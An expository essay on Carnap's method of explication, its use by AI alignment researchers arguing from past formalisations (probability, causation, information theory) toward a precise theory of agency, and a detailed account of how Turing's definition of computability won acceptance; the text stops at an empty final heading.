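# Carnapian explication and the historical record of making vague concepts precise: what it implies for agency

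## What does it mean to make a vague concept precise?

To explicate a vague concept is to replace it with a more exact one that can be used in its place for a stated purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a leading logical empiricist of the Vienna Circle, introduced the term in 1945, but the practice is much older. Physicists had already replaced "warm" and "cold" with temperature, and mathematicians had exactly defined limits, probability and computability, which their predecessors had understood more loosely. Other attempts have failed or have gone on for decades without a result that specialists accept. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, cite the successes as a reason to expect a precise and useful theory of agency, the capacity of a system to act in pursuit of goals. Judging whether this mixed record supports their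 expectation first requires a standard for what counts as success.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes Carnap's account of how to make a vague concept precise as the most widely accepted general outline of the method. His fullest statement of it is the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He needed a method because he wanted exact versions of "probability", which he thought covered two concepts, and "degree of confirmation". Scientists use these terms all the time but rarely define them. He called the vague concept the explicandum and the exact concept that replaces it the explicatum.

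### Clarifying first, defining second

Most scientific problems pair an exact question with an exact answer, as when someone asks for the product of 3 and 5. An explication must also give an exact answer, but its question contains a word whose meaning nobody has fixed. Carnap insisted that the wording of the question still matters. The investigator cannot make the explicandum fully precise at this stage, but has to do everything possible to make it at least practically clear, or the whole discussion may be wasted. Under Carnap's test, a listener understands a speaker's term well enough when the listener can correctly predict how the speaker will apply it in most simple, ordinary cases.

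One can clarify a vague concept by giving examples of the intended use, examples of uses to set aside, and perhaps an informal explanation. A person may say that by "salt" they mean the household substance and not the wide class of compounds that chemists call salts. This only clarifies the concept; they explicate it when they propose "sodium chloride", or NaCl, as a replacement. Likewise, one can specify that "true" is meant as it applies to statements and reports, not as in "a true friend". The logician Alfred Tarski's formal definition of truth is then a possible explicatum, or precise replacement. Carnap complained that philosophers tend to skip the clarification. They ask "What is causality?" or "What is life?" and start answering at once, without checking that the words in the question are clear enough to work from.

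In the second step, the investigator gives explicit rules for the explicatum that place it in a system of other scientific concepts. These rules usually take the form of a definition, though Brun (2015) points out in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that Carnap also allowed postulates and other devices. The result is a different concept, even where the word stays the same, so Carnap preferred to speak of replacing a concept rather than sharpening it.

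### The four criteria and the case of the whales

Carnap set four requirements for a good explicatum. It must be similar enough to the explicandum that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the explicandum, though he allowed considerable differences between the two. It must be exact, which means that the rules for its use have a precise form. It must be fruitful, which means that it supports many general statements (empirical laws for an empirical concept, theorems for a logical one). Last, it must be as simple as the other three requirements permit.

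Carnap's main illustration is the word "fish". He wrote that in prescientific speech it meant roughly an animal that lives in water, so people who called whales and seals fish were using the word correctly. Zoologists replaced this concept with another, which Carnap called by the Latin word *piscis* to keep the two apart. A *piscis* is a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and breathes through gills, so whales and seals don't qualify.

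According to Carnap, zoologists changed a rule of language when they stopped counting whales as fish; nobody had been mistaken about whales. The zoologists did have factual grounds for the change. Animals that live in water have far fewer other properties in common than cold-blooded vertebrates with gills do, so the new concept, *piscis*, allows more general statements. But the facts did not force the choice. Zoologists could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales and seals. It would have been more similar to the everyday concept of fish, but they passed it over because they expected it to yield fewer laws.

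Zoologists can now use the new word to say most of what people used to say with "fish", though they often have to structure the sentence differently. The replacement holds only for zoology. Brun remarks that the everyday concept remains perfectly suitable for fishmongers.

### How one measures "more" and "less"

All four criteria are matters of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, emphasises. For exactness there is even a rough formal measure. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess proposed that an expression U is more precise than an expression T when the admissible interpretations of U are some, but not all, of the admissible interpretations of T. If I(T) stands for the set of ways in which one can reasonably take T, the condition is

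∅ ≠ I(U) ⊊ I(T).

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap was sympathetic to this idea, and the same article gives a recent example of it. Astronomers had no binding definition of "planet" when they began to find new bodies orbiting the Sun that resembled the nine known planets, and they were unsure what to call them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto lost its status as a planet, while the other eight kept theirs. The rule excludes many of the readings that the older usage left open, but not all of them, since "nearly round" and "cleared" still leave some room for argument.

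Similarity is harder to define. Brun shows that the obvious measure, overlap (the share of things to which both concepts apply), cannot work in general. One of his examples is the number two. Set theorists who build numbers out of sets have identified two with {{∅}}, following Ernst Zermelo, and with {∅, {∅}}, following John von Neumann. These sets are different, so the number two cannot have been both before set theory. At least one of these explicata therefore has no overlap with the explicandum, yet both serve their purpose.

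What matters in such cases is whether the explicatum can take over the job. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this explicit with the ordered pair, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Mathematicians require one thing of a pair (x, y), that it keep track of which member comes first:

if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w.

Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition, (x, y) = {{x}, {x, y}}, meets the condition, because x is the element that belongs to every set inside the outer brackets. Few people would have said beforehand that a pair is a set of sets. That does not count against the definition by Quine's standard, under which any construction that satisfies the condition is adequate.

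Fruitfulness has no agreed measure. Carnap spoke of the number of universal statements that a concept supports, but a literal count is meaningless because any statement can be multiplied by trivial rewording. In practice people judge candidates by comparing them with one another. Brun would also widen the criterion to include usefulness for measurement, explanation, and practical decisions, none of which reduces to a number of laws. Simplicity mostly serves to break ties, since scientists readily adopt complicated concepts when they are useful enough.

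Brun makes two further amendments. First, he holds that some requirements do not come in degrees, so an explicatum is inadequate if its rules are ambiguous or lead to a contradiction. Second, he asks only that the explicatum be no vaguer than the explicandum, whereas Carnap insisted that it always be less vague. *Piscis* would be the better concept for zoology even if its borders were as blurred as those of "fish". This seems right, and it matters for reading the historical record because it means that most of an explication's value need not come from exactness.

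### Why no explicatum is the correct one

Carnap held that it makes no good sense to ask whether *piscis* is the right account of what a fish is, because a correct answer would have to match something definite, and the explicandum is not definite. One can ask whether and how far a proposal is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another. The answers depend on what the concept is for. On De Benedetto's (2023) reading of Carnap's later remarks, even whether a concept is exact enough depends on the task.

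Brun's example of "berry" shows how much the purpose can matter. Botanists count bananas and aubergines as berries, but not strawberries and blackberries. Their concept serves biological theory but is useless for cooking.

He also works through a full example, Friedrich Mohs's scale of mineral hardness. He first states the task, which is to define "harder" for minerals, in the sense of resisting scratches rather than bending or breaking, so that people can identify minerals by an easy and reliable test. He then sets the conditions that any definition must meet. Diamond must count as harder than most other minerals, and talc as not hard at all. If x is harder than y, then y must not be harder than x, and if x is harder than y and y is harder than z, then x must be harder than z. Only then does he define x as harder than y when x scratches y and leaves a visible mark. Finally, he judges that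 the definition works well because the test covers all minerals and almost anyone can do it, which outweighs the minor problem that some minerals resist scratching better on one face, or in one direction, than in another. An engineer who cares about dents would want a different explicatum of the same everyday word, but would not be disagreeing with the mineralogist.

A word may also need several explicata because it always had more than one meaning and nobody had noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "confirm". P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E, and P(H | E) is its probability given E. On one explicatum, E confirms H when P(H | E) exceeds a fixed threshold, say 0.5. On another, E confirms H when P(H | E) > P(H), meaning that the evidence raises the probability of H. A positive test result that raises the probability of a rare disease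 from 0.01 to 0.1 confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense. Evidence that lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 0.95 to 0.9 still confirms it in the first sense, because 0.9 is above the threshold.

Carnap failed to separate the threshold concept of confirmation from the concept of increase in parts of the 1950 edition, but distinguished them in the preface to the second edition. The distinction solved a puzzle raised by Carl Hempel, who had shown that a handful of plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Some of those assumptions hold for the threshold concept and others for the concept of increase, and the absurd conclusion depends on mixing them.

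### Does explication change the subject?

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher who studied the concepts of ordinary language, made the best-known objection in 1963. He thought that philosophical problems typically arise about concepts people use outside science. He argued that to lay down rules for an exact scientific concept "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the workings of the human heart.

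Carnap replied in the same volume that many philosophical puzzles come from the imprecision of ordinary language and go away when one uses a better concept in the contexts where they arise. He compared natural language to a crude pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes. But a special tool works better for certain jobs, and nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome (an instrument for cutting very thin slices) of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife correctly.

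Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, sides with Carnap on the method but finds this reply inadequate. The bacteriologist escapes criticism because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher has a problem about the ordinary concept that the pocketknife represents. If someone wants to know whether evidence makes a hypothesis more probable, in the ordinary sense of "probable", a result about a newly defined function does not answer the question until somebody connects that function to the ordinary sense.

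Maher's own defence is stronger because it claims less. To investigate whether an ordinary sentence S is true, one constructs explicata for the concepts in S, uses them to write a counterpart S′, and determines whether S′ is true. This doesn't settle whether S is true, but it helps in several ways. Trying to write S′ often reveals that S was ambiguous or incomplete. If the explicata have matched their explicanda well in other cases, that is some reason to expect a match here. And one can translate the proof about S′ back into ordinary terms and check whether it still looks sound.

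Maher tried to formalise a claim by the philosopher Jean Nicod that observing something that is both F and G raises the probability of the law "All F are G". The attempt showed at once that the claim was incomplete, because the effect of evidence depends on what else one knows, and Nicod had not specified that. Maher proved the formal version false for the case of no background evidence, and then found that the reasoning also made intuitive sense in everyday terms. Strawson had conceded that a constructed model could sometimes be of great help in such work.

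Strawson's objection that explication changes the subject is valid but limited. If people wanted the exact concept in order to measure, prove or build something, changing the subject may not matter. If they wanted to understand the concept they began with, a theorem about the explicatum is evidence about that concept, and the strength of the evidence depends on how well the explicatum has matched the original concept in other cases.

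### Similarity against fruitfulness

Strawson worried that an explicatum could be too unlike its explicandum, but it can also be too similar. If the two agreed in every use, nobody would learn anything new from the explicatum. Zoologists gained from *piscis* because it departs from "fish" in some cases. The mismatch a critic objects to may therefore be the source of an explication's value, though a concept that departs too far no longer explicates the original.

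A precise concept may have to be less similar to the vague one it replaces in order to yield more laws or theorems. Some philosophers regard this as a paradox central to all formalisation. It resembles the older paradox of analysis: if an analysis has the same meaning as the concept, it is uninformative, and if it has a different meaning, it is wrong. Carnap escapes the older paradox because he never required the two concepts to be the same. The remaining problem looks more like a trade-off than a paradox, though an awkward one, since there is no rule for how much similarity to give up for a given gain in laws or theorems.

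The losses can also accumulate, because one generation's explicatum may be the next generation's explicandum. Greek debaters argued by analogy and example as well as by strict deduction. Aristotle defined a *syllogismos* as an argument whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, which already excludes analogy and example. The formal system in his *Prior Analytics* is narrower still, since it treats arguments with two premises, built from sentences of four forms such as "All A are B" and "Some A are not B". Aristotle could work out which patterns of argument are valid within those bounds, something no one could have done for debate in general.

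### Where the method gives out

Brun finds three places where Carnap's account needs substantial extension. First, the explicandum and the explicatum usually belong to different systems of concepts, and the method has no rule for matching expressions across them. Everyone agrees that "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal" is a valid argument, and we would like a formal theory of validity to confirm this. But formal logic contains no English sentences. We can prove in it that Fa and ∀x(Fx → Gx) together entail Ga, but somebody then has to judge whether these formulas fairly represent the argument about Socrates.

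The method also handles concepts one at a time, but people rarely explicate a concept in isolation. Defining one concept requires others, which may also need explication, and virtues such as consistency and explanatory power belong to whole theories. Logicians who set out to explicate validity, for example, build a logic that contains a definition of it rather than adding a definition to an existing theory.

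Finally, Carnap described a sequence of steps, but in practice people go back and forth between them. A failed definition may expose an ambiguity that preliminary clarification had missed, as happened with "confirm". Sometimes the new meaning also enters ordinary speech and changes the explicandum itself. Brun cites "fish", because the zoologists' concept is now part of everyday language.

He also cautions that explication is not always the best thing to do. A theory with fairly vague concepts may do better overall than its more exact rivals, and it may be impossible to remove an inconsistency from a concept without making the concept vaguer.

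Carnap's criteria, with these corrections, suggest four questions to ask about a historical case. The first is which uses of the old word the exact concept could take over, and for whose purposes. The second is what it dropped, and whether anyone still needed that. The third is what people could prove, measure or build afterwards that they could not before. This goes further than Carnap, who counted only laws and theorems, but Brun's wider notion of usefulness allows for it. The fourth is what stayed in dispute. Disagreement need not mean that an explication has failed, since rival explicata may serve different purposes, as with the mineralogist and the engineer. It is a worse sign when the rivals are meant for the same job and nobody can say which does it better.

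## Why are past successes cited in the debate about AI alignment?

The best-known argument for expecting a precise theory of agency comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. In 2014 MIRI published its first agenda for agent foundations, mathematical research on what agents are and how ideal ones would reason and decide. The work had no obvious practical use, so MIRI's researchers had to explain why they expected anything to come of it. One reason they gave was that some vague concepts had become precise well before engineers needed them.

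### How MIRI made the case

Luke Muehlhauser's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) described a path with the three stages named in its title. Philosophers had disputed for centuries how people could learn what causes what, and some thought that only experiments could show it. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others proved that one can sometimes infer causes from observations alone, using diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, thought that the problems of building a safe and beneficial AI lay at various points along the same path.

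Muehlhauser's other example was Solomonoff induction, a formal recipe for prediction. It treats every computer program that could have produced the observations so far as a hypothesis, and gives more weight to shorter programs. He used this case partly as a warning. Some very sophisticated thinkers had announced that Solomonoff induction solved the problem of how to generalise from limited evidence, and he thought they were wrong, for fairly subtle reasons. He wrote that people are good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. In Carnap's terms, an explicatum can be exact and fruitful but still fail in an important use of the explicandum. Muehlhauser, who borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline", feared that such a mistake could be fatal once people build an AI that improves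 itself.

Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser, made the historical argument more fully in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He began with a thought experiment in which someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power.

An easier task than making diamonds is to score well on questions from an indestructible box that displays pictures, asks about them and prints a score for each answer. A program could go through every hypothesis about the box up to some size, discard those that conflict with its observations, and choose the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. Programmers know how to write this program, though it would be hopelessly slow. It doesn't have to interpret the hypotheses, because it only reads off the predicted scores. A diamond-making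 program would have no score to read, so it would have to find the carbon atoms inside its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it had learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares concluded that researchers lacked concepts as well as computing power.

Soares compared alignment researchers' position to that of Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that a famous chess-playing machine, the Mechanical Turk, must have a person hidden inside. Poe was right about the hoax, but he based his argument partly on the claim that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move does. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfect chess by searching the tree of possible moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion nearly half a century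 later, without searching the whole tree. Soares valued Shannon's in-principle solution for the concepts it supplied, such as the game tree, which practical programs could then use.

Soares also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation that proved useful once engineers had built computers. His other precedent was Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability on firm foundations after hundreds of years in which attempts to formalise uncertainty had led to paradoxes. Soares called Kolmogorov's work a particularly good analogy. He inferred that people are poor at predicting technology but, with enough effort, reasonably successful at developing theoretical foundations decades in advance.

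He returned to the subject in an update that MIRI (2018) published under his name, though colleagues wrote parts of it. There he called the aim of the research deconfusion, meaning roughly that people become able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. When he was ten, he couldn't understand how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, or what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides of the equation, and he wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were similarly confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, although he was a worse mathematician than they were, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

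The precedents Soares cited in 2018 are about passing understanding on to others. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena but could convey his intuitions only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. By Soares's account, James Clerk Maxwell condensed these into three lines. Archimedes did useful work in calculus about two thousand years before people could teach it to one another. Soares also listed Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis, the theory behind calculus.

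### Information theory as a precedent

Soares did not mention information theory in 2015, although Shannon is far better known for it than for chess. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made information theory his main example in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He started from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. In a familiar story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it makes produces tiny, useless ones, and when planners reward weight instead, it produces lumps of steel. Wentworth wanted definitions, which he called "True Names", that would still work under this kind of optimisation.

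He asked readers to imagine engineers who want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. They could make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. But zero correlation does not rule out a connection. If an internal signal X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the device leaks Y = X², then X and Y have zero correlation, yet anyone who reads Y = 0 knows that X = 0. Shannon's theory supplies a better measure, mutual information:

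I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent. In the example it is about 0.92 bits. If the engineers make it zero, no analysis of the leaked signal alone will reveal anything about X. This is a success, but the guarantee doesn't extend to someone who combines the signal with other information. For example, an encrypted message can have zero mutual information with the original and still reveal all of it to someone who holds the key. So even a definition this robust protects only against the threat its users had in mind.

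Others have since cited information theory too. The commenter aysja named it, along with Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments, in a comment on a 2025 post by Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers laid the argument out formally, but it seems to need five premises.

1. People were once as confused about computation, uncertainty, causation and similar concepts as they are about agency today.
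2. They overcame the confusion by working on the foundations directly.
3. The resulting theories proved useful, sometimes for machines that nobody had yet built.
4. Agency resembles these concepts in the respects that made success possible.
5. There is time to do the same for agency before people build AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

Even some researchers who work on agent foundations dispute the first premise, that we are confused about agency. *We are confused about agency*, an essay from early 2026 named after a common refrain in the field, puts a probability of about 65 per cent on "confused" being the wrong description. Economists, statisticians, decision theorists and computer scientists have studied agents, and they share powerful concepts such as probability. On this view, agency may be like biological life, which has some general principles and many different mechanisms,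 and is intricate but not mysterious. One commenter replied that physicists before Einstein could have said the same about space and time, since many of their equations used both and predicted accurately. The example shows that people can be deeply confused about a concept even when their theory works, but it gives no reason to think this is true of agency.

The second premise depends on what the pioneers were doing. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) takes computability theory as the model for a theory of agents, and argues that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. This is doubtful, because Turing wrote his 1936 paper to settle a question in mathematical logic. Altair's more general point, which doesn't depend on Turing's motive, is that once people had some experience of calculating machines, they could work out a good deal about computation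 by thinking. Altair believes that today's researchers have enough experience of agents to do the same, without experiments.

An anonymous critic replied to Altair that such examples are heavily selected, because people forget the much larger amount of elegant mathematics that turned out not to describe the world. The critic added that computation might be unique in how neatly it can be formalised, in which case anyone who compares agency to it is assuming what they need to show. Aysja answered that most experiments also come to nothing, and that the few great successes of abstract thinking account for a large share of scientific progress. This is a fair defence of funding such work, because a small chance of a very large gain can be worth paying for, but it does not make success with agency more probable.

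The argument then depends on the fourth premise, and even its proponents are cautious about that one. Soares wrote in 2018 that most of his colleagues did not expect solutions to the alignment problem to compress nearly as well as calculus or Maxwell's equations. The underlying dispute is about whether intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists define exactly, or like biological fitness.

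The fifth premise is that enough of the confusion can be resolved in time. It has no counterpart in the historical cases, because Kolmogorov and Cauchy had no deadline. MIRI considered this resolution "very possible" in 2018, and has since turned to public communication.

### Possible, likely or needed

People draw at least three conclusions from the precedents: that a precise theory of agency is possible, that it is likely, and that AI cannot be made safe without one. The precedents support these conclusions to very different degrees.

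Past successes are most useful as a reply if someone argues that agency can never be made precise because philosophers have discussed it for centuries without agreeing. Probability had a similar history before Kolmogorov, and that one precedent is enough to show that long disagreement doesn't prove impossibility.

To show that success is likely, one would have to know how often comparable attempts failed. Six successes would be encouraging out of eight attempts but not out of sixty. Soares wrote that many people who set out to put foundations under a new field have succeeded, which is true, but he didn't say how many tried. The closest example of a failure in the MIRI texts is Solomonoff induction, which Muehlhauser discusses, and even that was a partial success.

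The precedents give the least support to the claim that a theory is needed, and some are evidence against it. Archimedes got correct results without a formal calculus, and Faraday made his discoveries without Maxwell's equations. Wentworth concedes that competition and reputation led manufacturers to make good nails long before economists had robust mathematical theories of markets, and that people used an unbreakable cipher, the one-time pad, before anyone could prove it secure. He answers that people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often with disastrous results, and that with a powerful AI they might not notice the mistake until too late. Soares likewise accepted that AI developers could reach human-level AI without coherent concepts of what they were doing, just as evolution produced human intelligence, and this possibility was what worried him. Both base the need for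 a theory on a view about how dangerous trial and error would be with advanced AI, which the history of probability does not establish.

### How a theory might make AI safer

Proponents have also disagreed about what a theory of agency would be for. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found four claims that people had made for this research.

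The most modest claim is that the work produces some useful knowledge, whether or not other research would produce more. The researcher Wei Dai, for example, has said that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. A stronger claim is that nobody can align advanced AI while still confused about agency, though resolving the confusion need not require an exact theory. The other two claims do require one. Some people hope for a theory that lets them build, from the ground up, at least one AI system whose behaviour they can understand and predict well enough to be satisfied with it. Others want a theory that lets them understand and predict the behaviour of every system developers happen to produce that well. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for this last aim, but Wentworth has adopted it. He compares the theory he wants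 to statistical mechanics, which physicists use to predict what they could never calculate particle by particle.

Rice and Manheim condense the debate into a logical formula. With letters for its parts, the research deserves priority if

S ∧ ¬M ∧ (I ∨ (F ∧ U) ∨ G).

The argument from precedent bears mainly on whether people can find a precise theory, and whether they can find one that predicts arbitrary agents. It lends some support to the claim that people can use a precise theory to align AI, because earlier theories proved useful. It doesn't bear on whether AI safety matters or whether safety research on machine learning is promising. The debate also includes the claim that even an imprecise theory would help with alignment.

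Critics dispute different claims. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, denies F because he expects theories of rationality to remain too imprecise to support several further layers of reasoning. He also denies I, since an imprecise theory would be too many steps removed from a real system to help. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suspects that the details of good reasoning are "messy", which also counts against F. Daniel Dewey, who assessed the research in 2017 for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted U. Rice and Manheim report his observation that Solomonoff induction and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent based on it, were close to what MIRI wanted but did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. He also thought that an exact description of ideal reasoning might demand too much of any practical system.

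Dewey's doubt is the hardest to answer by citing precedent, because it would remain even if researchers developed the theory. Soares in effect replies with the chess example, in which programmers used Shannon's concepts without running his algorithm. But chess programmers already knew what they wanted the concepts for. Carnap's requirement that an explication serve a stated purpose matters here because a definition of agency that helps someone design an AI from scratch may be of little use for finding out what goals, if any, an existing neural network has.

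## Why did Turing's definition of computability win acceptance?

From the start, mathematicians needed a definition of computability to answer one question. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*, the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a procedure that would determine whether any given formula of first-order logic, the system with "all" and "some", is provable. Logicians already had such procedures for simpler systems. If a formula only joins whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not", one can check whether it is true for every combination of true and false statements. Hilbert and Ackermann expected somebody to find a procedure for first-order logic too.

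Someone who finds a procedure doesn't have to define "procedure", because other people can follow the instructions and see that they work. Proving that no procedure exists, however, requires a claim about every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. By the end of the 1920s, the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and John von Neumann doubted that Hilbert's problem had a solution, but nobody could prove that it had none without an exact definition of "procedure".

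### What a person can do by rote

The explicandum was what logicians called an effective, or mechanical, method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for such a method. It consists of finitely many exact instructions, and it produces the result in finitely many steps if followed without error. A person could in principle carry it out with only pencil and paper, and doing so demands no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all four conditions. The last condition is the vaguest, since nobody had specified what counts as insight. In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and the question was what such a person could do by following rules.

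Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, looked at what people do when they compute and set aside whatever doesn't affect the result. They write symbols on paper, often in squares like those in a child's arithmetic book. Turing thought a single row of squares, a tape, would work as well as a sheet. He took the number of different symbols to be finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar for anyone to tell apart. This is only a minor restriction, since people can combine symbols, as they do when they write 17 with two digits.

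Turing also assumed that a person can take in at most some fixed number of squares, B, at one moment. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number; one has to compare them digit by digit. He further assumed that when people shift their attention, the new squares lie within some fixed distance, L, of those they were just looking at. A reader looking up Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper may have to tick off the digits to be sure it is the right one, so finding the theorem takes more than one step.

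The person's next action depends only on the symbols in view and on the person's "state of mind". Turing took the number of these states to be finite for the same reason he took the number of symbols to be finite, and noted that people can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more down. He divided the work into operations so simple that each one changes at most one symbol or shifts attention a short way, and may also change the state of mind.

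For readers who might doubt that states of mind can be counted, Turing described a person who does only one step at a sitting and each time leaves a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape then determine everything that follows, so the argument need not mention the mind.

### A machine that does the same work

A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a finite set of symbols, a finite set of states and a finite table of rules. At each step it scans one square. The table specifies what to print, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next, based on the current state and the scanned symbol.

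Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. It has four states and starts in state b on a blank tape.

| State | Print | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | right | c |
| c | nothing | right | e |
| e | 1 | right | f |
| f | nothing | right | b |

In state b, the machine prints 0 on square 1 and moves to square 2. In state c, it moves to square 3. In state e, it prints 1 there and moves to square 4. In state f, it moves to square 5 and returns to state b to repeat the cycle. It skips every second square because Turing reserved those for rough work. The printed digits form the binary fraction 0.010101…, which equals 1/3, so 1/3 is a computable number. Turing showed that π and e are computable as well.

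He also gave a version of this machine with only one state, in which he allowed several moves in a single step. On a blank square it prints 0. On a 0 it moves two squares to the right and prints 1, and on a 1 it moves two squares to the right and prints 0. The symbols on the tape now record what the four states recorded before, just as a person can write things down instead of keeping them in mind.

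A machine that imitated a human computer directly would have to scan B squares at once and jump up to L squares. An ordinary Turing machine can get the same result by reading and moving one square at a time. So if Turing described the human computer correctly, his machines can do whatever a person can do by rote. Conversely, a person with a pencil can do whatever a Turing machine does by following its table. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values can be found by an effective method. It is also named after the American logician Alonzo Church, who made an equivalent proposal in the same year.

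### What the definition made provable

Because the table is finite, Turing could encode it as a number. In his code, the first row of the example becomes 3133253117 and the whole machine becomes a 47-digit number. One machine can therefore take another's description as its input. Turing designed a universal machine that reads any other machine's description and produces the same output as that machine, roughly as a modern computer runs a stored program.

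The same trick shows that there are things no Turing machine can do. Some machines eventually halt and others run for ever. Suppose that a machine H could always tell which, given the number of a machine and an input. One could then build a machine D that takes a number n, uses H to find out what machine n does with n as its input, and does the opposite. If H's answer is "halts", D goes into an endless loop, and if the answer is "runs for ever", D halts. But D has a number too, say d. With d as its input,

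D halts if and only if D does not halt.

This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The logician Martin Davis formulated this halting problem in the 1950s, though people usually credit it to Turing.

Turing's own argument was about whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever, as the one for 1/3 does. He supposed that some test could settle this, and imagined a machine that applies the test to 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whenever it finds the number of a machine that passes, it copies one digit of that machine's output: the first digit for the first such machine, the second digit for the second, and so on. Eventually it reaches its own number. To copy the next digit, it must first compute its own output up to and including that digit, so it gets stuck. But if the test worked, the machine would print for ever, so no such test can exist.

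From this Turing derived that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. He then showed how to write, for each machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A machine that solved Hilbert's decision problem could therefore tell whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which Turing had just proved impossible. Church had published the same negative answer a few months earlier. Hilbert and Ackermann removed the sentence about their expectations from the next edition of their book.

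Turing's theorem is strictly about his machines. It answers Hilbert's question about procedures only if the Church–Turing thesis is true, so it mattered whether other logicians accepted his definition.

### Why agreement between definitions was not enough

Two other exact definitions already existed. Church and his students had developed the lambda calculus, in which one writes numbers as expressions and calculates by repeated substitution. The number 2, for example, is λf.λx.f(f(x)), the instruction to apply f twice. A function is lambda-definable if one can find its values in this way. Kurt Gödel, building on an idea of Jacques Herbrand's, defined recursive functions in 1934 by means of equations. Two equations define addition:

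x + 0 = x,
x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1.

By substitution, 2 + 2 = (2 + 1) + 1 = ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1 = 4.

Kleene recalled in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that lambda-definability came first, from work done between 1931 and 1933, and that its acceptance as an exact version of calculability was quite unexpected. He and Church proved that the lambda-definable functions of positive integers are the same as those defined by Gödel's equations. Turing proved that his machines compute exactly these functions. Emil Post independently described a worker who marks and erases boxes by fixed rules, much like a Turing machine. Every later definition has given the same class of functions. Such convergence is rare, though researchers later looked for it in the theory of randomness.

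In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church made the first published proposal to identify effective calculability with these exact notions. He counted the agreement between the two definitions as evidence for it. Gödel had supplied one of the definitions himself, but he had called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" when Church put it to him. He was not convinced that his equations covered every kind of recursion.

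Gödel had reason to be careful. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that anyone can calculate by rote but that is not primitive recursive. Until then, one could have hoped that the primitive recursive functions, a simpler class, contained everything calculable. Georg Kreisel later objected more generally that agreement among several definitions does not rule out a systematic error, because they may all leave out the same thing.

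Church did offer a more direct argument. He suggested that a function is calculable if each of its values can be derived in a system of logic, step by step. But to show that such functions are recursive, he had to assume that each step is recursive, and he gave no compelling reason for this. Turing gave reasons by arguing from the limits of human attention and memory to the limits of his machines. Gödel then accepted the thesis and described Turing's analysis as correct "beyond any doubt". Church himself conceded that Turing's definition made the match with the ordinary notion immediately evident.

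Different definitions agreed on the same class of functions, which seems to have made it hard to believe that the class was an accident of anyone's notation. The reason to think it was the class people had meant seems to have come from Turing's analysis of the explicandum.

### Can anyone prove the thesis?

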